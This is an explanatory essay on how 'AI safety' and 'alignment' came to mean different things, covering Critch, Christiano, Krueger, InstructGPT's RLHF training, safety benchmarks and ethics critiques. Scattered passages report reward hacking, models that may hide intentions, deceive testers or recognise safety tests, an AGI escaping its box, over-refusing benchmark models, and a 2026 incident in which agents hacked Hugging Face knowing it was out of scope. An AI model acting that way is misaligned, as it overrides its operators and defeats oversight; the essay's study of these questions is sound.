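| Fairness | 6/10 | Makes researchers think about society and unequal power |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | Studies how algorithms can make decisions for groups |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | Could let rival institutions and countries check each other's AI |
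| Accountability | 8/10 | Prepares the way for holding AI companies to account |

Critch gave the two lowest scores to robustness and preference learning, which the community regarded as central. Robustness was one of the "Concrete Problems", where it was called distributional shift, and preference learning, in which machines learn what people want, had been Russell's main approach to value alignment. Fairness and accountability, which most people would have called AI ethics, scored far higher. By Critch's scores, then, whether research was classed as safety or ethics was a poor guide to how much it would help prevent extinction.

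His main objection to robustness and preference learning was that companies have strong reasons to fund them anyway. A company can't sell an unreliable product, and advertisers have always wanted to know what people like. He argued that faster progress in these areas would mostly bring powerful systems into wide use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He extended this criticism to alignment research as a whole, and apologized to anyone on the "alignment" forum who might take offense.

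Critch was more hopeful about research that anticipates what the public will demand of AI. Legislators rarely require something that looks technically impossible. A company can call a demand unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years away, but this gets much harder once researchers have published one. He thought fairness research had already helped in this way, whether or not the researchers cared about extinction.

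Critch argued for accountability by comparing AI companies with drug companies. Most companies are not allowed to make synthetic viruses. Those with permission have to follow safety rules, and outside auditors check that they do. But a technology company, Critch wrote in 2020, could develop a misaligned superintelligence in its own laboratory without breaking any rule made to prevent it. He hoped that researchers who disliked unaccountable programs would come to dislike unaccountable companies too.

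A calculation in the post shows why he worried about large numbers of interactions. Suppose that people delegate tasks to AI systems a million times, and that any one of the delegations could in principle lead to extinction. If each is independently safe with probability *p*, all of them are safe with probability *p*<sup>1,000,000</sup>. For this to be even 55%, *p* has to be at least 99.99994%. The arithmetic assumes independence, but in reality the same precaution might make all million delegations safe, or the same flaw might make them all dangerous.

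### Objections to the scores

Christiano disputed the reasoning about robustness. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough, so better research only changes the release date. Christiano thought it more plausible that they weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, research that makes reliability easier to achieve also makes the released systems more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in these decisions that he could treat it as the only one.

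Christiano also thought that Critch had overlooked the standard argument for alignment research. That argument is that future AI systems may competently pursue things nobody wants, and that this is less likely if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do. Critch had instead said that alignment research might help as a metaphor for governing AI worldwide, or as a means of controlling an AI built to make the world safer, which Critch regarded as a plan to take over the world. Christiano also opposed taking over the world, but pointed out that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements.

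Other commenters doubted that companies would do enough without help. One expected them to release systems with "slipshod" alignment, good enough to pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but not to prevent a catastrophe. Another argued that the areas at the bottom of the list were among the best ways to meet the public demands that Critch cared about. If the public demands that chatbots almost never trick people into thinking they are human, researchers need a way to train that behavior, which is close to preference learning, and a way to make sure it persists in unfamiliar situations, which is robustness.

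One commenter objected on political grounds to the high scores for fairness and accountability. He or she argued that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless, for example when established companies capture their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, and the commenter did not see why its details would serve the interests of Europeans. Critch answered that he valued the law mainly because governments had begun, with it, to decide what technology companies may do. He agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

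Much of the disagreement was about which disaster was most likely. Critch thought existential catastrophe was more likely to come from other causes than from individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He thought giving everyone a loyal and powerful AI would "turn up the volume" on what each person could do, without making society better at surviving the result. Shah had estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if nobody made a special effort to prevent them, and he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance could handle the other risks. No one in the debate had much evidence, because the systems in question did not exist.

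In a later discussion, Critch said he had meant to tell people that alignment wasn't "the only game in town", not that they should stop working on it. Christiano replied that Critch's wording had come very close to telling them to stop. Critch decided that in future he might simply encourage people to work on both, and Christiano agreed that this would probably provoke less resistance.

### Krueger's case in 2023

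In the February 2023 post where he called "alignment" a rebranding, Krueger argued that people should use the word only for intent alignment. One of the two other uses he had heard was getting AI systems to do what people want, which he considered too broad because most AI research is about that. He suggested calling that work "AI engineering", and added that machine-learning researchers found it "annoying and ridiculous" when people worried about extinction acted as if nobody else cared whether systems worked as intended.

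The other was the whole effort to keep AI from causing human extinction. Krueger objected that this use makes intent alignment sound like the only way to prevent extinction. He offered several counterexamples. Governments can reduce the risk by coordinating, which is not technical work. Researchers can reduce it by finding ways to check whether a system is aligned, which doesn't make the system more aligned but may stop someone from releasing it. And perfect intent alignment might still end in disaster. He wrote that "the world might end by noon" if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow.

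This is a more extreme version of the thought experiment in *ARCHES*, but it leaves out the hopeful possibility that people a million times smarter might also be far better at reaching agreements quickly. The example still supports Krueger's point, which was only that a good outcome isn't guaranteed.

He proposed that researchers say what technical work they do, and use "existential safety" for their shared problem. He did not think anyone could yet say exactly which technical work belonged under that heading, and he welcomed arguments about it. The term would therefore tell people what the researchers were trying to achieve, but not what technical work they did.

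One participant replied that "AI existential safety" would quickly get shortened to "AI safety", which would again suggest self-driving cars. In their circles, "safety" could also mean preventing harassment, as in "community safety". The participant knew of no good short phrase for technical work on existential safety, and half-jokingly suggested renaming the Alignment Forum "AIdontkilleveryoneism". Someone else thought that changing the words was futile, because even "catastrophic risk" could come to mean accidents that kill dozens of people. In their view, the only way to get a mainstream word for catastrophes on the scale of humanity was to make the idea mainstream.

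Wei Dai still wanted "AI alignment" to have its broad meaning, but he was willing to say "AI x-safety" when the risk of confusion was too great. He noticed that this name was inaccurate too, because Bostrom's "existential risk" includes futures in which humanity survives with its potential greatly reduced. Critch had raised the same problem in the comments on his 2020 post. He said that if he could rewrite Bostrom's terms, "existential risk" would mean a risk to humanity's existence, and anything comparably bad would be an "existential-level risk". He suspected that it was too late, since Bostrom's meaning was already on Wikipedia.

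Some people did use the name. In a passage quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger called "AGI existential safety" the most popular term that was fairly unambiguous for making the arrival of AGI go well, and said he was content to use it until someone found a better one. Burden and colleagues subtitled their academic history of the subject "A History of AI Existential Safety". Krueger still referred to "the AI x-safety community" in his 2026 essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*.

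### Six cases

The easiest way to see how the definitions differ is to apply them to the same events:

- **Car:** A self-driving car fails to notice a pedestrian and hits her.
- **Loan:** A bank's model turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group, which nobody intended.
- **Mistake:** An AGI that sincerely wants to help its operator misjudges a repair to the power grid, and hundreds of people die.
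- **Box:** An AGI wants to seize power, but its makers keep it sealed off and it never hurts anyone.
- **Coup:** A general orders an obedient AGI to help him take over the world. It does, and his regime lasts forever.
- **Displacement:** Thousands of companies have AGIs that do what their owners ask. Together they create an economy that no longer needs people, and its pollution eventually kills everyone.

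In the table, "yes" means that the case is a failure of the kind that the definition is about.

| Definition | Car | Loan | Mistake | Box | Coup | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as avoiding risks (Critch) | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety as preventing accidents (Amodei and colleagues) | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Value alignment (Russell) | No | Probably | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
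| Broad alignment (Yudkowsky) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | No | Yes | No | No |
| Behaving as the user intends (Leike and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| AGI safety (Byrnes) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Existential safety as preventing extinction (Critch and Krueger) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
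| Existential safety, including comparable harms (Critch) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. The loan model is a safety failure if discrimination counts as a risk or an accident, but Amodei and colleagues treated fairness as a separate subject. It is probably a value alignment failure, because the bank gave the model an objective that left out something people care about. The car had a reasonable objective but failed to detect what was in front of it. Christiano's definition doesn't apply to either system, since neither is sophisticated enough to be trying to do what anyone wants.

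Christiano and Russell, whose definitions concern motives, would call the boxed AGI misaligned however good the box is. By definitions based on results, little is wrong as long as it stays inside, but that is a large assumption. Critch and Krueger wrote that someone might release a dangerous system by mistake, hackers or soldiers might steal it, or it might escape on its own. An AGI that has a real chance of escaping already poses an existential risk, even if it has done no harm so far.

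The coup is the clearest case against using "alignment" in Christiano's sense to name the whole problem. The AGI does exactly what the general wants, so the coup is not an alignment failure, and Byrnes would not call it a failure of AGI safety either. *ARCHES* excludes it from existential safety because people survive, while Critch's later definition includes it if permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction.

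Whether displacement is a failure of intent alignment is harder to say, because it depends on what the owners "want". They asked for profits and got them, but they surely did not want to die. Critch and Krueger observed that any extinction caused by AI could be described as AI failing to do what humans want. If "want" has the idealized meaning that Christiano gave it in his dispute with Wei Dai, an aligned AGI should foresee the danger, warn its owner, and help the companies agree on limits. Critch did not want to rely on that. He thought developers should design AI systems from the start to fit into a society, with features such as transparency that let outsiders see what the systems are doing and whether it is fair.

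## "Alignment" becomes a name for training language models, 2020–2026

In 2020 Critch thought the meaning of "alignment" was relatively unlikely to drift. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 that year, and within a few years many researchers were using "alignment" for the training that turns such a model into a useful assistant.

GPT-3, a language model, had learned to predict the next word of a text from a vast amount of writing on the internet. It could do many tasks that nobody had trained it to do, but it did not follow instructions. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, who by then worked at OpenAI. If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with requests to explain climate change and then the big bang to a six-year-old. A web page might continue this way, since the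 first request could be one item in a list.

Users who understood this could work around it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger gives the example of typing "Strawberry -> Fraise", "Orange -> Orange" and "Apple ->", after which GPT-3 would supply "Pomme". The model could already translate, but it had to learn to do so when asked. Many AI researchers had thought it silly to talk about what an AI wants. According to Krueger, GPT-3 showed them that getting an AI to want to do what people want is a different problem from making it more capable. He says the problems he had worked on for years became central to AI "almost overnight".

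### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it that March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Christiano and others had developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and it resembles the reward modeling that Leike proposed at DeepMind in 2018. Christiano and Leike also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

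The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors made up.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked the answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
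3. The model from the first step answered 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The researchers used the difference between two scores to predict the probability that a contractor would prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, which is σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)). The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices more probable. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices, so contractors could supply a lot of data quickly.

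The third step needs a restraint, because the reward model only approximates the contractors' taste. A model that pursues high scores too hard may find answers that score well for bad reasons, which is the reward hacking that "Concrete Problems" had described. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had the model maximize

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*)),

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model loses points for favoring answers that the earlier model would rarely have given.

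Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The researchers also tried giving GPT-3 a helpful introduction with some examples, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best one, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Even a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The third step took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

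InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when summarizing a text or answering questions about it (21% against 41%). But it was no less biased, and it still made simple mistakes. For example, when the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer treated the premise as true and listed several possible reasons.

### Which part of Christiano's definition this covers

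Under Christiano's 2018 definition, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. RLHF helps by giving the model information about what people want, without anyone having to write it down as rules, and by rewarding the model for acting on that information. GPT-3 could already translate and summarize, so much of the improvement from RLHF looks like a change in the model's dispositions rather than its abilities.

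But RLHF rewards answers, and contractors cannot see why a model gave a particular one. A model that is trying to help and a model that is only trying to get high ratings will both often be rated highly, but they may behave differently once nobody is rating them. Christiano had pointed out in 2018 that a system is not necessarily trying to achieve what its training rewarded.

Ouyang and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring honesty. This required comparing what the model said with what it believed, but "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs". They instead measured whether its statements were true, although a model can say something true that it does not believe, or something false by mistake.

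The paper followed Leike's definition of alignment, behaving as the user intends, rather than Christiano's. In practice, it counted a model as aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". By that standard, a made-up fact is a sign of misalignment even if the model lacked the correct information, which Christiano would have called an honest mistake. The paper therefore used "alignment" partly to mean ability, which Christiano had tried to exclude from the term.

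It is also unclear who the operator was. The contractors judged answers to other people's prompts, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers, and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. The researchers acknowledged this, saying they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, not to "human values". In training, they favored helping users even with harmful requests, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually obeyed harmful instructions. By Christiano's definition, this obedience is not a failure of alignment if the operator really wants the harmful thing.

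### The case that this is the original problem

Earlier alignment research had consisted mostly of theory and experiments in small artificial settings, whereas InstructGPT was a product with paying customers. Ouyang and colleagues still saw their work as part of the same subject, because they were looking for methods that would also work on future AI systems. They thought it better to improve the alignment of existing systems than to focus "abstractly" on ones that did not exist yet. They acknowledged that some problems may appear only in AI systems that surpass people, but working on existing systems let them find out quickly which methods worked.

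The researchers also saw RLHF as a component of later methods. Several proposals for aligning superhuman AI depend on it, and OpenAI had already used it to train a model to summarize whole books, a task that is hard for people to judge directly. InstructGPT followed some instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. The researchers valued this generalization because people cannot supervise an AI on every task it will perform.

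Finally, they cared about what they called the "alignment tax", any loss of performance from aligning a model. Developers may reject a safer method if it makes their product worse. RLHF lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, but the team reversed most of the drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step.

The argument about cost is the strongest of these, since a method can protect people only if someone uses it. The evidence from other languages is weaker because the team did not measure this ability systematically, and the model often replied in English to a request in another language. The examples also come from tasks where a person can recognize a good answer. A contractor who cannot tell whether a plan is sound will reward one that looks sound, much as the judge in MIRI's 2016 example might reward a plagiarized novel. The book summaries address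 this problem more directly, but a contractor with enough time can still check a summary by reading the book.

So RLHF was progress on the problem as Christiano and Leike understood it, though it did little to address the part that most worried MIRI. People who had worked on the original problem, not outsiders, called this training "alignment".

### A technique and a product

Once the technique worked, many people took "alignment" to mean the technique itself. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, called alignment "a set of techniques" in use at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and noticed some "terminological confusion" between alignment and safety. They wanted to make AI safe through logical proofs of ethical principles instead. Their title makes sense only if alignment is one possible means to safety. Their proposal would have been alignment research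 by Yudkowsky's broad definition, which covers whatever makes an advanced AI produce good outcomes.

In April 2026, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* described alignment research in practice as work on concrete problems in existing systems, through RLHF, robustness, interpretability and evaluation. These topics cover much of what Amodei and colleagues had called "AI safety" ten years earlier. Krueger thinks AI researchers came to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, although the original problem was getting them to *want* to do it.

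The most pointed criticism was about money. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes Christiano's definition and argues that, at companies with products to sell, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". It describes focus groups as an earlier form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also argues that the training teaches a chatbot to sound good without changing much underneath, and gives an example: asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both described a shy, studious "Mei" who chafed at her parents' expectations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the point about product development.

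OpenAI had a commercial motive. When it announced InstructGPT, it made the model the default for all its customers, and Kahn observed that most businesses would care more about a trustworthy model than about its academic test scores. Critch had predicted in 2020 that companies would pay for research on preferences whether or not anyone worried about extinction. But a method that sells well can also reduce a danger, and the essay in The Gradient accepts that the companies might achieve both. Its evidence shows that their incentives favor work on products, but not that this work is useless for anything else.

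"Safety" and "alignment" therefore broadened for different reasons. According to Krueger, researchers who worried about extinction deliberately broadened "safety" to make their work respectable. "Alignment" broadened without such an effort because a version of it improved products. Earlier disagreements about the term also made this easier, since they had left no settled definition for a chatbot company to violate.

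### Looking for another name

Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's 2014 agenda, explained in 2022 why he called his work "alignment" rather than "safety". He said that people who heard "safety" tended to think that a harmless but useless AI would count as success, or that nobody should ever take a risk. Soares wanted AI to make the long-term future go extremely well, and he considered safety only one part of that. He added in passing that "alignment" was itself "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new word, but he did not explain the cause.

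His own standard for "safe" was very low. Following Yudkowsky, he called an AGI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not consider that risk acceptable, but he thought anyone who could get it that low, for an AI powerful enough to stop others from destroying the world, would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the risk much further. He compared this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can usually improve. The comparison is loose because engineers can run a circuit again after it fails.

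Soares objected that "safety" aimed too low, not that it had become too broad. Yudkowsky's later position is closer to the common account. A commenter in an online argument about the label "doomer" said that Yudkowsky had campaigned to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with "AI notkilleveryoneism". The commenter quoted him as saying that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics" with ties to the academic left. Another participant thought Yudkowsky was wrong, because people usually called those topics "AI ethics". If the quotation is accurate, Yudkowsky did come to reject "safety" because it had been diluted, but long after MIRI chose "alignment", and in favor of a different replacement.

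"Notkilleveryoneism" is hard to dilute because nobody would use it to describe making a chatbot more polite. But it is awkward to use in a grant application, and it doesn't cover futures in which people survive under a permanent tyranny. The commenter said that few people had adopted it, so the movement had no name its own members endorsed, and gave this as an excuse for saying "doomers", which some members considered rude. The commenter also doubted that a milder name such as "AI pessimist" would last, because outsiders could take it over as they had taken over "AI safety".

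A LessWrong user suggested splitting the subject in two instead. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. The user's Twitter polls had found people about evenly divided over which of these "alignment" meant. The user compared "alignment" to a field called "Gud Car Studies" that combined the people who build engines with the people who decide where to drive. The user thought nearly all technical alignment work was about aimability. Without a separate word for goalcraft, the user argued, researchers would keep choosing aimability, where they could improve a metric and publish a paper, and someone unscrupulous might end up choosing the goals.

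The comparison works for a strawberry-copying machine, but less well for InstructGPT. OpenAI's contractors were choosing the destination and steering at the same time, because whenever they ranked a helpful answer above a harmless one, or the reverse, they taught the model what to value. Christiano had also counted clarifying the meaning of "what the operator wants" as part of alignment. Still, with the two words, it would have been easy to ask a company which of the two it claimed to have achieved. One person suggested "technical" and "game-theoretic" alignment instead, using the second term to acknowledge that AI regulation will not settle the conflict between people's visions of society.

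Bensinger preferred to keep one ambiguous word and explain it. He distinguished three overlapping efforts under the name "alignment":

- getting an AI to try to do what it thinks the user wants, which is Christiano's intent alignment;
- getting an AI to carry out a few specific and very difficult tasks safely, such as the strawberry task, in order to end the period of greatest danger;
- getting an AI to work out fully how to make the future good, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

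He thought the second and third needed better names. All three are about powerful AI, so the list has no separate entry for making current chatbots behave, which was by then the most common use of "alignment". Intent alignment comes closest, since Bensinger described it as mostly about making AI generally helpful.

### Scholars study the ambiguity

Academics began to study the confusion itself. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that rallies people because it has no fixed meaning. Almost nobody opposes "alignment with human values", and each group can fill in its own values. Kirk and colleagues found that researchers used the word to mean matching people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions, expectations or goals, and occasionally to mean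 preventing existential risk.

Researchers can't stay vague about what "alignment" means when they collect data, because contractors need instructions. Kirk and colleagues proposed that researchers state whether they are asking about something broad, such as which answer is better, or a specific trait, such as honesty, and whether they define it for the contractors or let them use their own judgment. If OpenAI gives its reviewers detailed rules on political bias, a reviewer who disagrees has made an error, whereas on a site that asks visitors which of two chatbots they prefer, disagreement is information about the visitors. Some researchers treated disagreement as both legitimate and mistaken. One early paper on RLHF called the quality of a summary "subjective" and, on the same page, considered averaging away disagreements as noise.

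These two decisions clarify whose preferences a model learns, but not whether it is trying to satisfy them. Many papers leave even the first point unclear. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that definitions were inconsistent and that some papers gave none.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) went further in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* and argued that the meanings conflict. They distinguished three ideals. "Task reliability", under which they put InstructGPT, means that an AI does what its developers want. "Social judiciousness" means that an AI does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" means that a highly capable AI does not pursue goals that are bad for people.

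If a company trains a model to make up fewer facts, the model becomes more reliable, which may reduce misinformation. But it also becomes more competent, which could help it deceive its overseers if it is badly motivated. If a company trains a model to keep anything alarming out of its written reasoning, users will like the model better, but it may learn to hide its intentions.

Jha and colleagues considered the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice, and agreed that some measures help with more than one. Filtering the training data, for example, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of reliability. But they said they had found no published argument that the ideals are compatible in general. They had no measurements of their own either, and left others to test questions such as how often reducing made-up facts makes a model better at scheming.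 Their examples show that a single "alignment" score could hide a real conflict, but not how large or common such conflicts are.

### What the benchmarks measure

If "alignment" meant something distinct from ability, tests of alignment should not simply rank models by how capable they are. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this by combining the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

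| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes about social groups | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

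MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were the alignment tests. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could improve its alignment scores just by building a larger model and then advertise the improvement as safety, which they called "safetywashing". They did not say this of all safety research. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a company could not fix sycophancy just by making its models more capable.

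InstructGPT seems to contradict this finding, since a small model with RLHF beat one more than a hundred times its size. Part of the explanation may be that by 2024 every chat model in the comparison had learned to follow instructions, which left ability as the main difference between them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the best models without such training did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. These tests measure whether people or other models rate an answer highly. Their high correlation with ability shows that they are poor measures of alignment in Christiano's sense, not that such alignment is the same thing as ability.

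Later tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have a similar problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests on models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came out safest on AgentHarm. On R-Judge, it wrongly labeled 96% of the harmless records it reviewed as unsafe, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm rates a model safer the less of a harmful task it completes, whether it refuses or tries and fails, so an incompetent model can look safe.

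The choice of statistic mattered as much as the choice of test. On R-Judge, the official score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have had an official score of 0.69, beating five of the 21 models. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but the flaw in the official score comes from how it is calculated.

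### Being aligned and being shown to be aligned

Krueger's main complaint in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* is that people confuse an aligned AI with one that has been shown to be aligned. He calls showing this "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be much harder than making the AI aligned. Developers train a model by trial and error rather than programming its goals, and the result is hard to inspect. Krueger writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it means the model seems aligned to the company. InstructGPT's makers were more careful and called their models "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

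He lists four other confusions. People call an AI "aligned" as if this were all or nothing, although every model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. They mix up a tool that behaves as intended, such as a translation app, with an agent that understands its owner's values well enough to be given "the keys to the kingdom". They assume that today's methods will work on a superintelligence, which might deceive its testers, or might work quite differently from current models if other AI systems designed it. And they treat solving alignment as if it would prevent every catastrophe, although companies might align powerful AI with profit, or a small group might use it to seize power.

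Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is more pessimistic about assurance. He cites mathematical results showing that no finite number of observations can generally certify an AI's behavior over an unlimited range of inputs. He notes that these are worst-case results, and they do not rule out checking a particular system for a particular fault. Krueger's complaint does not depend on them, since a company could give much better evidence than its own impression without a proof. Testing also has practical problems. In one experiment that Großmann cites, models trained on descriptions of how safety evaluations work then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, possibly because they recognized the tests.

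Großmann also warns against judging alignment by results alone. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, exactly as its operators wished. If transformers later caused great harm, someone could then call that AI misaligned, though nothing about it had changed. If every bad outcome counts as misalignment, no one can test beforehand whether a system is aligned. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's broad definition and a reason to prefer one like Christiano's, which is based on what the AI is trying to do, even though that is hard to find out.

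Occasionally there is direct evidence that an agent knew what its operators intended and did something else. In 2026 the evaluation organization METR investigated a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and called it a "misalignment incident". As Großmann recounts, one agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. Investigators could tell this from an honest mistake because the agent had written down its reasons.

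## Objections from AI ethics and safety engineering

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, had only recently learned that "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant different things when he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety for a year. He told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other", like the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front in Monty Python. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the joke exaggerated but finds more truth in it than he would like.

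MIRI, Christiano and Critch all worried about catastrophe and argued over what to call the work of preventing it. Critics in AI ethics object that this community took over words that should also cover current harms, while those in safety engineering object that it misunderstood the word "safety".

### Harms that are already happening

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who were also trying to limit AI's damage to society criticized it for dwelling on speculative risks while the industry was already hurting people.

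Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, started from this quarrel. They considered the picture of two hostile camps a caricature and blamed some of the trouble on the vocabulary. Using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that discrimination by police software is not a safety issue for the people it affects, though it probably is one to a man arrested because a face-recognition program mistook him for someone else.

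Critics had two complaints about the term "alignment". First, it can be a euphemism, since "misalignment" is a mild word for a biased program that damages someone's job prospects or credit score. Second, it suggests two well-defined things that only need lining up, although people's preferences can conflict with one another and with what is good for them. For example, people who have long been disadvantaged sometimes learn to expect very little, so an AI that gives them exactly what they ask for may serve them badly.

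The complaint about euphemism fits the way companies use "alignment" better than the way MIRI used it, since Yudkowsky described the danger bluntly. But the same word now has both mild and alarming uses. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), "alignment" suggests moral harmony between people and machines in public debate, while a "misaligned" system is one that shows unintended behavior. A company that has stopped its chatbot from rambling can truthfully call it better aligned, and readers may take this to mean that the chatbot has better values.

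*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, citing Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, makes the more serious charge that describing "misaligned" AI as a threat to human survival helps the companies that build AI evade accountability. This could happen if people came to blame the machine's goals instead of the company that released it. But calling an AI misaligned does not excuse the company, just as a flaw in a bridge's design does not excuse the designer, and the 2023 letter was addressed to the companies.

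Bristow and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the other names. They considered "ethics" a poor label for one side of the dispute because concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position too. "Short-term" can sound belittling, and the problems it refers to, such as bias and inequality, will last a long time. "Long-term" flatters the people who use it, and some of the dangers it refers to may arrive within a decade. They settled on the capitalized terms "Ethics" and "Alignment" as shorthand for the stereotypes they were trying to debunk.

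### One field for every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose counting a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or a catastrophe. They expect that many researchers would accept this definition, but find that the field often treats catastrophes caused by future systems as its real subject.

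Critics in these fields judge a definition partly by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on present systems, and its methods have no special connection to catastrophe. The causes of large and small harms also overlap. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because it learned from text containing both. A definition that assigned bomb instructions to "safety" and hate speech to "ethics" would hide this shared cause.

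Harding and Kirk-Giannini also ask which definition would do more to reduce harm. If the field is about future catastrophes, anyone who experiments on a present-day model has to add the premise that the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems. Two teams could run almost the same experiment, but only the team that already worried about catastrophe would think to add this premise, so only its paper would count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping and expect it to affect policy as well, because governments that want advice on AI safety will consult the people whom the term covers.

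They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places. They oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any label, so Critch's term "existential safety" would not satisfy them. But he would agree that the two fields overlap, since he rated research on fairness and accountability as far more valuable for preventing extinction than research on robustness.

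Their definition covers less of AI ethics than it appears to, because it leaves out work whose purpose is not to reduce harm, such as getting justice for people whom an AI system has already hurt, or explaining a decision to someone simply because she is entitled to an explanation. These are not marginal concerns in AI ethics, whose best-known conference is called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

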